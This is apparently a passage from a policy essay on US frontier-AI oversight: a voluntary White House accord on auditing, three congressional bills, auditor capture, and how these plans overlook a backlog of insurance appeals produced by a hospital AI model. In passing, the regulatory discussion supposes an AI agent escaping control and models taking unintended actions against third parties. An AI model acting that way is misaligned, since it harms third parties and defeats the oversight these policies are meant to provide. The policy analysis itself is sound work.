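The US government has been working instead on how to check the companies that build the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

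A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has since set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that board reviews are also due in January.

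Congress has three proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

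| Plan | What assessors would examine | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies' internal controls and the safety of their models | Voluntary changes under the eye of the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models | The government could block a model, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model before its release | The government could refuse approval |
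| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models, with government evaluators inside the companies | The government could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for some harms to others |

All four plans start from the model and its developer, so they might suit an escaped agent or a model that helps someone make a weapon, but they would probably miss the backlog. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. A regulator deciding whether to block a dangerous model would have no reason to block one that writes good letters. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but the hospitals intend to send every appeal.

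The original FRONTIER bill, from July, called for assessments of catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards, to avoid rules that differ from state to state. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. That matters for the backlog because states, which regulate most health insurers and run most courts, are better placed than a federal AI regulator to take responsibility for it.

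The task force could use the January standards to require every audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Auditors still would not have to look at insurers or courts, but readers would be less likely to mistake a good audit for a finding that the model is harmless to society.

### The case against new owners

Extra reviews can duplicate existing ones. One engineer who went through several rounds with the ESR found the last one "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the process differed from an IRB's. But 25 of the 35 small grants needed no reply, and Bernstein and colleagues think that initial screening by staff could halve the number of proposals academics have to read. In their 2024 letter, the Stanford scholars also advised the US National Science Foundation that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take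 less time than creating a separate process. A hospital could similarly add someone from an insurer to its existing panel.

Shared responsibility can also leave everyone waiting for somebody else to act. This is a serious weakness of councils, and a broader mandate would make it worse. It would help to name one member as the lead for each harm and require that member to publish a decision by a fixed date, even if the decision is to do nothing. The financial council requires regulators to adopt a recommendation or explain their refusal, which is a useful start, although a regulator can comply by giving a poor explanation.

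The main worry about the American plans is capture, where the companies under review gain control of the reviewers. Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

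Auditors have incentives too, particularly if the companies choose and pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for them. Both articles are by people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but their concern is reasonable. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board could supervise AI auditors. It would make them more honest and competent within the scope of their audits, but somebody would still have to decide whether that scope was wide enough.

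Delay may be the hardest objection to answer, because reviews delay deployments and the new institutions also take time to set up. If a review holds back the appeals model for six months, patients with good cases lose six months of help. But most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, and a backlog that grows by 2,000 appeals a month would reach 36,000 in that time. A duty to report figures could begin much sooner than a duty to seek approval, and it need not delay any launch. The hospitals could start sending their monthly totals to the state's insurance regulator as soon as they launch the model.
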